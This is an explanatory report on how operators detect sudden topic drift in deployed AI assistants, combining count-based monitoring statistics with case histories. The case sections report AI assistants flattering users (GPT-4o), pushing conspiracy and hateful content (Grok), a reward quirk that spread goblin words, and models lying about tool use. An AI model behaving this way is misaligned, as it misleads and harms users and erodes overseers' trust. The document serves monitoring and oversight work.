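# Detecting sudden topic drift in the conversations of a deployed AI assistant

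## What sudden topic drift is and how its detection is measured

Sudden topic drift is an abrupt change in how often a deployed AI assistant brings up a particular subject. Most subjects come up at a fairly steady rate in the answers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Grok, because their millions of users ask for much the same mix of things each week. If someone alters the assistant's instructions, retrains it or changes the documents it draws on, the rate for one subject can jump. The assistant may then mention a political controversy to people who asked about sport. Each of those people sees one strange answer, and only the operator, the company that runs the assistant, can look at all the answers together. The operator needs to detect the change in rate soon after it happens, without frequent false alarms.

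A theme is any subject, phrase or idea that a reader or software can judge to be present or absent in a response. South African politics is a theme, and so is the word "goblin". Steering means that the model raises a theme the user's prompt did not call for, whatever the cause, intended or not.

### What the traffic consists of and what a log holds

An assistant's traffic is the stream of prompts that users send and responses that the model returns. Much of it is mundane. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them. OpenAI's products had more than one billion weekly active users in September 2026, along with 2.5 million businesses (Friar, 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*). Two months later, OpenAI's Adam Fry put ChatGPT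 at 1.2 billion (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI publishes message counts less often, but in August 2025 it said that users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day, or more than 125 million an hour (Newsio, 2025, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users*). ChatGPT has gained many users since then, so the present number is presumably a good deal higher.

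The operator can keep a log entry for each exchange. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, reduces an entry to the prompt with its context, the response, and any later feedback from the user or a tool. An operator will also want the time, model version, product and language, so that it can divide the traffic into segments, such as everything one model version wrote or everything in Portuguese. Logs also contain private material, such as medical worries and unfinished novels, which is a reason to work with counts where they are enough. Even counts can reveal something about a person, so some operators apply differential privacy to them. This guarantees that one record barely changes what the operator publishes, and is usually achieved by adding noise.

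The model receives a system prompt before the user's messages. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions on matters such as tone, tools and delicate subjects, and most users never see it. Willison (2025) quotes an instruction from an old ChatGPT system prompt to adapt to the user's tone and preference. A remark that seems to a user to come from nowhere may therefore follow directly from the system prompt.

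Suppose the operator samples 100,000 responses each hour, about one in 1,250 at the 2025 volume, and a given theme normally appears in 10 of them. At that rate, the theme appears in about 12,500 responses an hour across the full traffic, and any of them can end up as a screenshot that looks like proof of tampering. Even a single mention in a randomly drawn response is weak evidence. If the operator initially put the chance of a tenfold jump at one in 10,000, that mention, which is ten times likelier after such a jump, raises the chance to about one in 1,000. Many mentions in the sample are much stronger evidence. If responses mention the theme independently of one another, the probability of 100 or more mentions in an hour that should bring 10 is below one in 10⁶⁰, and the probability of 1,000 or more in ten hours, where 100 are normal, is smaller still.

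Xie argues that a deployed model's outputs depend on one another, since people adapt their next prompt to the last response, and one long conversation about the theme can put several mentions into the sample. Taking at most one response from each conversation removes part of this dependence. Real counts will still vary more than independent ones would, so calculations that assume independence somewhat overstate how well the monitor performs.

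### Where a change can enter

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to cause sudden topic drift. The servers attach the prompt to each request, so an edit needs no training and affects every conversation they handle once they have the new version, which can take only minutes. xAI, the maker of Grok, dated an unauthorized edit to Grok's system prompt to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* places the off-topic answers about South Africa in the early hours of the same day.

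A change in the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, takes far longer to prepare but can still arrive abruptly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 29 April that the reversal was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones. Replacing the weights for everybody thus took a day or so. The company had first tried an overnight edit to the system prompt, according to an employee's message in Willison. A staged rollout also makes the change in the data more gradual. If the old weights produce the theme in 10 of every 100,000 responses and the new weights produce it in 100, the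 hourly sample contains about 19 mentions when a tenth of the traffic runs on the new weights, and reaches 100 only when the rollout ends.

Many assistants let users choose a personality, which is set at least partly by text in the system prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, for example, quotes the text behind ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" option. An edit to this text can take effect as fast as any other prompt edit, but only for people who have chosen that personality. The effects can be very concentrated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of all other responses. A habit can also spread beyond the personality, as this one did when training carried it into other modes.

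Retrieval is the step where an assistant searches the web or a database and adds what it finds to the prompt. According to Fry's account in Schwartz, ChatGPT does this for questions about people, places and things that need current information, and for many questions about finance and health. Retrieval can introduce a theme without any action by the operator, because other people own the pages and can edit them. The effect begins seconds to days after an edit, when the assistant next fetches the page or the search index refreshes its copy, and it is limited to requests that trigger a search.

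Routing can also cause drift. A large assistant runs on many servers, commonly with several model versions at once, and software decides which server and version handle each request. A faulty configuration on one group of servers affects only that group's share of the traffic. The operator can also change the shares, often within minutes. If one version mentions the theme more than another, moving traffic between them changes the overall rate even though neither version has changed. Xie gives a longer list of places where drift can arise, including the tools a model calls and its refusal policy.

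### Three causes of the same rise

The number of responses that contain a theme can rise for reasons unrelated to steering. The most common reason is surely that users ask about the theme more. For example, when a government falls, thousands of people ask the assistant what happens next, and its responses contain the theme because their prompts did.

The unsolicited-mention rate is the share of responses in which the model raises a theme absent from both the prompt and the earlier conversation. News about a fallen government should leave that rate roughly unchanged, whereas steering pushes it up. It also helps to measure breadth, the number of unrelated kinds of request in which a theme turns up. Engadget's list of questions that drew remarks about South Africa from Grok includes ones about the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. To measure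 breadth, an operator needs a way to sort requests. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a classifier with 53 categories that the company uses for its own usage research. If a theme normally stays within two of those categories and now occurs in thirty, the news is unlikely to be the cause.

The chart can also rise because the mix of users has changed. Suppose the theme appears in 5 of every 100,000 responses in one language and 55 of every 100,000 in another. When 10% of the traffic is in the second language, the operator's hourly sample contains 10 mentions. If that share grows to 20%, the sample contains 15, even though the model's behavior and what speakers of each language ask have stayed the same. The unsolicited-mention rate can shift for the same reason, since it can also differ between groups of users.

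Gradual changes in who uses an assistant and what they ask for are well documented. OpenAI found that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, and that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in almost every country. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all usage. These changes matter little over a few hours, but a launch in a new country or the first day of a school term can change the mix of conversations much faster.

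### Sudden and gradual drift

Sudden drift has a changepoint, an unknown moment at which the distribution of the data changes. For example, a theme might appear in 10 of every 100,000 responses before the changepoint and in 100 after it. Gradual drift has no changepoint. A theme that grows by 2% a day doubles in five weeks, but an operator who compares each hour with the same hour a day earlier sees a rise from only 10 to 10.2 responses per 100,000, too small to prompt a closer look. Operators can catch this growth by also comparing against an older record, but they will then get more alarms about slow changes in the users.

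Whether drift looks sudden or gradual depends partly on the timescale. OpenAI writes in *Where the goblins came from* that its models' taste for goblin metaphors "crept in subtly" over several generations of models. But The Decoder reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of one of those models, GPT-5.1. At that rate, a theme that normally appears in 10 responses would appear in 27 or 28, a considerable increase for anyone counting that word at the time.

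### Baselines, false alarms and delay

An operator needs a baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare with new traffic, to call a count abnormal. A single average is seldom enough, because how often a theme appears depends on the time of day and the time of year. For example, recipe requests rise before dinner and tax questions rise before the filing deadline. The simplest monitor built on a baseline is a control chart, which plots a statistic, such as the hourly count, over time and triggers an alarm when it crosses set limits.

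A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. The average run length is the expected time until a false alarm, so longer is better. Detection delay is the time from the changepoint to the alarm, and it should be short. Xie describes the classical problem as detecting the shift while controlling false alarms and minimizing delay. These two aims conflict. Moving the alarm limit farther from the baseline reduces false alarms from chance variation but lengthens the delay, because an alarm then requires stronger evidence of a change.

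How much this matters depends on the size of the shift. In the example, the hourly count varies around an average of 10. If mentions are independent, it lies between 4 and 16 in about 96% of hours. A shift to 100 mentions is far outside that range, but a shift to 15 is within it. About one ordinary hour in twelve has 15 or more mentions, and after the shift roughly one hour in eight still has 10 or fewer. The table gives the average results for an operator who checks each hour's count separately and raises the alarm when it reaches a fixed limit.

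| Alarm when the hourly count reaches | One false alarm every | Delay after a shift to 15 | Delay after a shift to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 20 | 12 days | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| 25 | 2.4 years | 90 hours | 1 hour |

The choice of limit hardly matters for detecting the large shift, so a cautious operator may as well take the highest. Even if the change comes at half past the hour, that hour's sample contains about 55 mentions, so the alarm comes about thirty minutes after the change, plus the time the software needs to judge the responses. A higher limit mainly delays detection of the small shift. To detect that shift within a working day, an operator has to either accept a false alarm about every twelve days for this one theme or stop treating each hour separately. Over a full day, the baseline gives 240 mentions and the small shift gives 360, while chance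 moves the daily total by only about 15 either way, so a method that accumulates counts across hours would have enough evidence to detect the small shift.

A change confined to one segment is harder to detect. A personality setting with 2.5% of the traffic contributes 2,500 responses to the hourly sample. If the theme becomes ten times as frequent within that setting, the whole sample goes from 10 mentions to a little over 12, which is too small a rise for any limit in the table to catch quickly. Within the segment the rise is tenfold, but the counts are small, going from one mention every four hours to two and a half an hour. The operator can get larger counts by sampling small segments more heavily than their share of traffic.

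### Embeddings

Counting only works if someone has named the theme in advance. Embeddings partly remove this requirement. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A sentence about a goblin in the wiring is closer to one about a gremlin in the engine than to a recipe for soup. Each response becomes a point in a space of many dimensions, and an hour's sample becomes 100,000 points. If 90 unrelated answers suddenly include a passage on the same subject, their points move towards one another, and the operator can search for the new cluster without knowing its subject. How far they move depends on how much of each answer the passage takes up, so a single stray sentence in a long reply about baseball may barely change the embedding.

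## How past cases came to light and how long it took

Since the spring of 2025, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) have published explanations of at least six cases in which an assistant's behaviour changed for many users. Only some of these were topic drift in the strict sense. In others the assistant flattered users or gave careless answers, but the operator still had to notice a change spread across a lot of traffic. A full timeline would date the change, its first visible effect, its first detection, the repair and the public explanation, but few of the published accounts include all five.

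### Grok and South Africa, May 2025

Grok has an account on the social network X, where it publicly answers people who tag it. On 14 May 2025, many of those answers brought up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked Grok about a player's statistics. Grok answered with a figure, then discussed farm attacks and a disputed anti-apartheid song.

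xAI labeled its time for the prompt edit, 3:15 a.m., as "PST". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* converts this to 6:15 a.m. on the US East Coast. (California keeps daylight time in May, so a literal reading of "PST" would put the edit an hour later.) The off-topic answers began in the early hours, at an unknown time, and 404 Media wrote that Grok kept returning to the subject "all afternoon". If that means afternoon on the East Coast, the behavior lasted at least five or six hours.

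The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits the first documentation to Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times. Toler posted four screenshots that day and wrote, "I can't stop reading the Grok reply page," according to VentureBeat. Neither account gives the hour of the post. Toler could see the pattern because X displays Grok's answers one after another, a view that users of a private assistant never get. Several users also noticed and told Grok that its answer was off topic, but it apologized and then returned to the subject of South Africa.

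The share of Grok's answers that the edit affected is also unknown. According to The Daily Beast, NBC News reviewed several days of Grok's posts and found more than 20 that raised the theme in reply to unrelated questions. That is probably an undercount, since most such posts had disappeared by Wednesday afternoon, and there is no total number of answers from which to calculate a rate. xAI had the logs but published no figure.

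Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the behavior stopped within a few hours and that many of the answers were deleted. xAI restored the earlier prompt but did not say when it had done so or when its staff had learned of the problem. It explained the incident late on Thursday, roughly 40 hours after the edit, having ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

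By then outside experts had largely worked out the cause without access to xAI's systems, because the theme appeared in answers to so many unrelated questions. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Guzdial suspected added text in the prompt because Grok was disregarding questions of every kind. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but thought a botched round of extra training was possible.

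xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, because whoever made the edit had got around the existing review. It also promised a round-the-clock team for incidents "not caught by automated systems". That wording suggests that xAI already had automated checks on Grok's answers and that they had missed this change or caught it too late, but the company did not describe them.

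Users had also found an earlier edit in February 2025, according to Platformer. It was an instruction that kept Grok from naming Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Because this edit suppressed a theme, a monitor that looks only for increases would have missed it. A drop can be just as easy to detect. If a theme normally gets 10 mentions an hour and the mentions are independent, an hour with none would occur by chance about once in two and a half years.

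### Grok again, July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a more detailed timeline from xAI. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code that runs before a request reaches the Grok account on X, which brought discarded instructions back into use. xAI "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m.

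xAI therefore took at most 13 hours to notice the problem, and the bot kept running for at least three more hours while xAI investigated. Much of the time before xAI noticed was night in California, when the round-the-clock team it promised in May should have been most useful. The promised review of prompt edits might not have helped, because the old instructions came in through a code update.

It is unclear whether xAI's staff or the public noticed first. In its apology, reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI thanked the X users whose feedback helped "to identify the abuse". In a statement from the same week, quoted by CBS News, the company began its account of the response with "Since being made aware of the content". Users therefore probably alerted xAI, but neither statement gives a time.

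xAI looked for the cause with ablations, removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behavior changed. It traced the behavior to a few lines, including an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. Because of these lines, Grok tended to continue whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. The unsolicited-mention rate would therefore have counted answers in which Grok brought up Nazis unprompted, but not those in which it joined in with a user. An operator who wants to catch both has to count all mentions as well.

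Musk gave a brief explanation on 9 July, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The full explanation followed late on Friday 11 July, four days after the update.

### Flattery that passed the tests, April 2025

In both Grok cases, many of the individual answers were plainly wrong. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was harder to judge. According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers noticed before the public release that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company's formal evaluations looked good, and none of those required for release measured flattery. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

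The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff made the stopgap edit to the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the old weights, which took about a day. OpenAI published its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025), which also says the reversal followed widespread reports from users. A longer account followed on 2 May. OpenAI was therefore sure of the problem about three days after the rollout began and had undone it by about the fifth day. There is no record of when the first user complained.

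In this case, a chart of user approval could have looked healthy all weekend, because users may well press the thumbs-up button when the model praises them. Approval can therefore rise because of the fault the operator wants to find. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training this version, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had been holding flattery in check.

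### Claude's degraded answers, August and September 2025

Anthropic's problems the following summer lasted much longer. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three faults in the systems that run the model. The first began on 5 August, when routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers sent far more requests to the wrong servers, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

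Some users complained in early August, within days of the first fault, but Anthropic found these complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers did not immediately connect the jump to the load change made that day. They corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the first fault began, but the correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. On 9 September, Anthropic posted a notice about two of the faults on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate them. It published a full explanation on 17 September.

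The company's evaluations missed the decline because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users' reports also contradicted one another, because each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware and the routing tended to keep a user on the same server. Someone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to get a run of poor answers, while others noticed nothing wrong.

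Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit "how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude" (post-mortem, quoted in Willison, 2025), especially when users have not submitted the conversations as feedback. Engineers therefore could not freely open the bad conversations to identify and reproduce the problem. The company did not estimate how many days this added.

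If 0.8% of Sonnet 4 responses came from the wrong server, an hourly sample of 100,000 would include 800 of them. That would be ample evidence if software could recognize each one, but these responses were only somewhat worse than they should have been. One of the later faults was easier to recognize because it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a simple program can count those. That fault lasted from 25 August to 2 September, and Anthropic afterwards added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

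### OpenAI's goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

The goblin case is the closest of these to a pure change in how often a theme appears. OpenAI had the data to see the change from the start, but no reason to look up that particular word. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

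OpenAI did not find these levels especially alarming at the time. A single mention of a goblin in a metaphor is harmless. The company has since said the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, so the date of the change is uncertain. The rise also came in steps over several models, which a detector can miss if its baseline is updated with recent traffic.

Users and employees both noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4, which led to a second investigation. It found that the creature words were concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to compare answers with and without the creature words that the model had produced for the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with goblins or gremlins higher.

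The reward applied only in Nerdy training, but mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Rewarded answers happened to mention goblins, so the model mentioned them more often, and some of its answers then became examples for further training. When staff searched the examples prepared for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as habitual words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

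OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count, and mentions of goblins by the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 fell. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and mentions rose again with that model although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed at once, and the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the Codex prompt. It published its explanation on 29 April. If the response to a training fault is slow, the next model can pick up the habit too, and restoring an old prompt or old weights is then no longer enough.

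### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic went through a similar episode in the spring of 2026, this time with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives dates for three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. It reversed this on 7 April, after 34 days.
- On 26 March it released a faulty update that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. It repaired this on 10 April, after 15 days.
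- On 16 April it added limits on the length of answers to the system prompt, and it removed them on 20 April, after four days.

Users again complained first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but once more found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool initially reproduced the problems, partly because many employees used a different version of Claude Code from customers. An unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning also suppressed the deletion fault in most sessions, even when staff tested public versions.

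Several weeks of testing before release missed the effect of the third change. Later ablations with a wider set of tests showed that the added prompt text lowered performance by 3%. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April, 50 days after the first change. The company credited the users who had sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples, and promised to roll out risky changes gradually, run a broad set of tests on every edit to Claude Code's system prompt, and have more staff use the public version.

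The latest case, from August 2026, is also the least explained. Some people who used Grok through its website received paragraphs of meaningless words. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language article relaying TechCrunch's findings, reports that affected users noticed the problem on the morning of 19 August and that complaints filled Grok's forum on Reddit. The next morning, Grok's account on X called it a rare, temporary glitch and pointed to the official status page, which showed every service working normally. *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (The American Bazaar, 2026) also reports that xAI described its services as operational. Status pages commonly track whether servers respond, so a server that returns gibberish can still be shown as working. Neither article gives the cause or time of the change, or the time of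 any repair.

### Who noticed first

Times in the table start from the date of the change, where that date is known. "Repair" means the end of the behavior, or the first measure that removed its main cause.

| Case | Time to first known notice | Source of notice | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Before release; about 3 days until OpenAI was sure | Expert testers, then users and internal signals | 5 days |
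| Grok, May 2025 | Hours, exact time unknown | X users and a reporter | Hours, exact time unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | 13 hours at most | xAI and X users, order unknown | 16 hours |
| Claude, August 2025 | Days; about 3 weeks until Anthropic investigated | Users | 30 days for the first fault |
| Goblins, from November 2025 | Unknown; within weeks of GPT-5.1's release | Users' complaints about tone and one researcher | About 4 months after the first count |
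| Claude Code, March 2026 | Days | Users | 34 days for the first change |
| Grok, August 2026 | Unknown | Users | Unknown |

The first to notice were often people outside any monitoring system, including employees who were just using the product. None of the three companies said that an automated alarm on live traffic first alerted them, although phrases such as OpenAI's "internal signals" could refer to one. People seem to have noticed a problem faster when a single answer looked stranger. Anyone who asks about baseball and gets an answer about farm murders knows that something is wrong. One goblin or one mediocre piece of code proves nothing, and in those cases the operator took weeks or months to act on what people had told it. Aggregate counts are most useful in such cases, provided that the operator is counting the right thing.

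The sample is badly skewed, however. A company that catches a bad prompt edit in ten minutes and reverses it has little reason to publish a post-mortem. If monitors caught 95 of every 100 such changes before anyone outside noticed, the public record would consist mostly of the other five, and monitoring would look useless. The record also omits changes that nobody ever noticed, which biases it the other way by making delays look shorter than they are. Grok is probably overrepresented too, because its answers on X are public. The cases show that large operators can overlook or misread a change for weeks, but we cannot infer from them how often monitoring works.

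## Turning conversations into counts of themes

An operator can count themes in three main ways. The first is to search for specific words with a program. OpenAI began counting mentions of "goblin" this way only after a researcher suggested the word. The second is to have a language model answer a yes-or-no question about each theme on a list. The third is to have a model summarize conversations so that software can group the summaries. Each successive method costs more and catches some things that the cheaper ones miss.

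### Counting words and phrases

A word counter lists the terms that occur in a response. It needs no language model, so an operator can run it on all the traffic instead of a sample, which makes it very sensitive to small changes. In the full traffic, a term at the running example's normal rate appears in about 12,500 responses an hour. If mentions are independent, chance typically moves that total by about 110 either way, so a rise of 5%, or 625 mentions, would stand out within the hour. In practice, the daily rhythm of the traffic moves the total by more than chance does, so the smallest rise the counter can detect depends on the quality of the baseline.

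The operator does not have to choose the terms, because a program can count every word and two-word phrase and list those whose frequency has risen most against the baseline. "Goblin" would have had a good chance of appearing on such a list, along with many words that rose for harmless reasons.

The weakness of this method is that one theme can be expressed in many different words. Grok could discuss South African politics by mentioning farm attacks, a song or a land law, so an operator would need a list of such terms in every language. The method also counts appropriate uses of a term, such as mentions of goblins in a fantasy game, where the user presumably wants them. An operator can remove many of these matches with almost no extra work by counting a response only if the user has not used the term in the conversation.

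### A classifier for each listed theme

A classifier here is usually a language model given a fixed question, such as "Does this response mention South African politics?" It reads the response, along with the prompt if needed, and returns yes or no. It can recognize a theme in unfamiliar wording and in most major languages.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran 20 such classifiers on ChatGPT conversations from which software had removed identifying details. Each classifier checked the last response of a conversation for one kind of misbehaviour. The rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 responses, so the running example's 10 per 100,000 is realistic. The rate of lying about tools rose from 65 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. The team froze each classifier's instruction before making such comparisons.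 An operator has to do the same, because a reworded instruction or a newer grading model can change the count by itself.

Most of the cost comes from reading the text. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) assumed 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) per conversation and 300 for the instruction. At the 2024 price they used for a small model, $0.25 per million tokens, reading 100,000 conversations one time would have cost $32.50. An operator who asked about each of 1,000 themes separately would have paid $32,500 for each hour's sample. Putting many questions into one instruction greatly reduces this cost.

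Another way to save money is to have a cheap model discard irrelevant conversations first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations that might weaken users' control over their own lives, used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this. The screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and later stages could not recover the rest. If a second classifier then recognizes 95% of the relevant conversations it receives, the two stages together find about 86% of all relevant conversations.

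However good the classifiers are, they cover only the themes on the list.

### Clustering summaries: Clio

Anthropic built Clio to find out how people use Claude without deciding beforehand what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues describe a pipeline with five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and extracts attributes that the paper calls facets, such as the language, or a summary of the user's request in at most two sentences.
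2. An embedding model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It assigns each summary to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a name and description that set the group apart.
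5. The model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad categories at the top and up to thousands of narrow ones at the bottom.

Clio also removes private details at several stages. Analysts see a map of named clusters, which they can colour by size or growth.

To test the pipeline, the team generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages from 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy exceeded 92% in every language. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set of chats about harmful subjects. These results date from 2024 and depend on the models of that time. The categories also averaged nearly 1,000 chats each, so the results are weak evidence of how well Clio handles a theme that occurs ten times in 100,000 responses. Tamkin and colleagues warn that k-means can group rare topics badly.

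The estimated cost, in 2024 prices, was $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. Extracting the facets accounted for $45.00, naming the clusters for $3.75 and building the hierarchy for $0.06. A run on every hourly sample would have cost about $1,170 a day, or $430,000 a year, which is a small expense for a company with a billion users.

If k-means starts afresh each hour, it draws the boundaries between clusters in different places, so a cluster's count can jump even when the traffic hasn't changed. The operator can avoid this by assigning each new summary to the nearest cluster centre from the baseline period. The operator can also set aside summaries that are far from every centre and cluster them separately, since a new theme is likely to appear among them.

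### Asking what the assistant brought up

Clio's main facet is the answer to "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", which is the wrong question for detecting topic drift. If someone asks for a baseball player's statistics and the answer drifts to South Africa, an accurate summary still describes a request for baseball statistics, and Clio puts the conversation in the sports cluster. The instruction for summaries also forbids proper nouns, to protect privacy, so even a summary that mentioned the digression would have to leave out "South Africa".

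Tamkin and colleagues point out that the question asked about each conversation determines which conversations end up close together. An operator could ask which subjects the assistant raised that the user had not. Ninety otherwise unrelated conversations with the same digression would then produce similar summaries, which k-means could group into one cluster.

Two projects have asked roughly this question about the assistant's responses. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than facts. They used a model to name the values that Claude's responses expressed, including any that Claude introduced itself. The model found 3,307 distinct values, and human reviewers judged its extractions accurate 98.8% of the time. However, a value such as "historical accuracy" usually shapes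 a whole answer, whereas a stray theme may take up one sentence.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, describe anything the assistant had done wrong, and cluster the descriptions. One habit this uncovered was ending almost every message with the same offer of further help, eight times in a row. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models, so mood is a useful guide to where to look. But searching by mood would miss themes that users ignore or enjoy, such as the goblins, which many users probably enjoyed.

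### The unsolicited-mention rate and breadth

To measure the unsolicited-mention rate, software checks for the theme in the user's prompt and the earlier conversation as well as in the response. The earlier conversation must exclude the system prompt and any retrieved documents. Otherwise, an edit that added South Africa to Grok's system prompt would have made every later mention of it look solicited.

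Each column of the table describes one hour's sample of 100,000 responses, assuming that the model always mentions the theme when the prompt does and that OpenAI's 53 request categories are the same size.

| | Normal hour | News event | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the theme | 8 | 98 | 8 |
| Responses with the theme | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsolicited mentions | 2 | 2 | 92 |
| Categories with two or more unsolicited mentions | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | about 27 |

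A chart of responses alone would show the same tenfold rise for the news event and for steering. The news event also increases the number of prompts that mention the theme, whereas steering increases unsolicited mentions in responses instead. If the steering comes from something like a system prompt that applies to all requests, those unsolicited mentions rise across many kinds of request.

The table's last row is a simple measure of breadth. It includes only categories with at least two mentions, because a single mention is weak evidence. If the 92 unsolicited mentions were equally likely to fall in any of the 53 categories, the average would be 1.7 per category, and about half the categories would have fewer than two by chance. A larger sample would show more of the true breadth.

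Entropy needs no such cut-off. If pᵢ is the share of the theme's unsolicited mentions that fall in category i, the entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and exp(H) is the effective number of categories. This number is 1 if all mentions are in one category and 30 if they are spread evenly over thirty. With eight mentions in one category and two in another, it is about 1.6. The effective number cannot exceed the number of mentions, so an hour with ten mentions will look narrower than an hour with a hundred even if the underlying pattern is the same. The operator should therefore compare periods with similar numbers of mentions, or pool several quiet hours.

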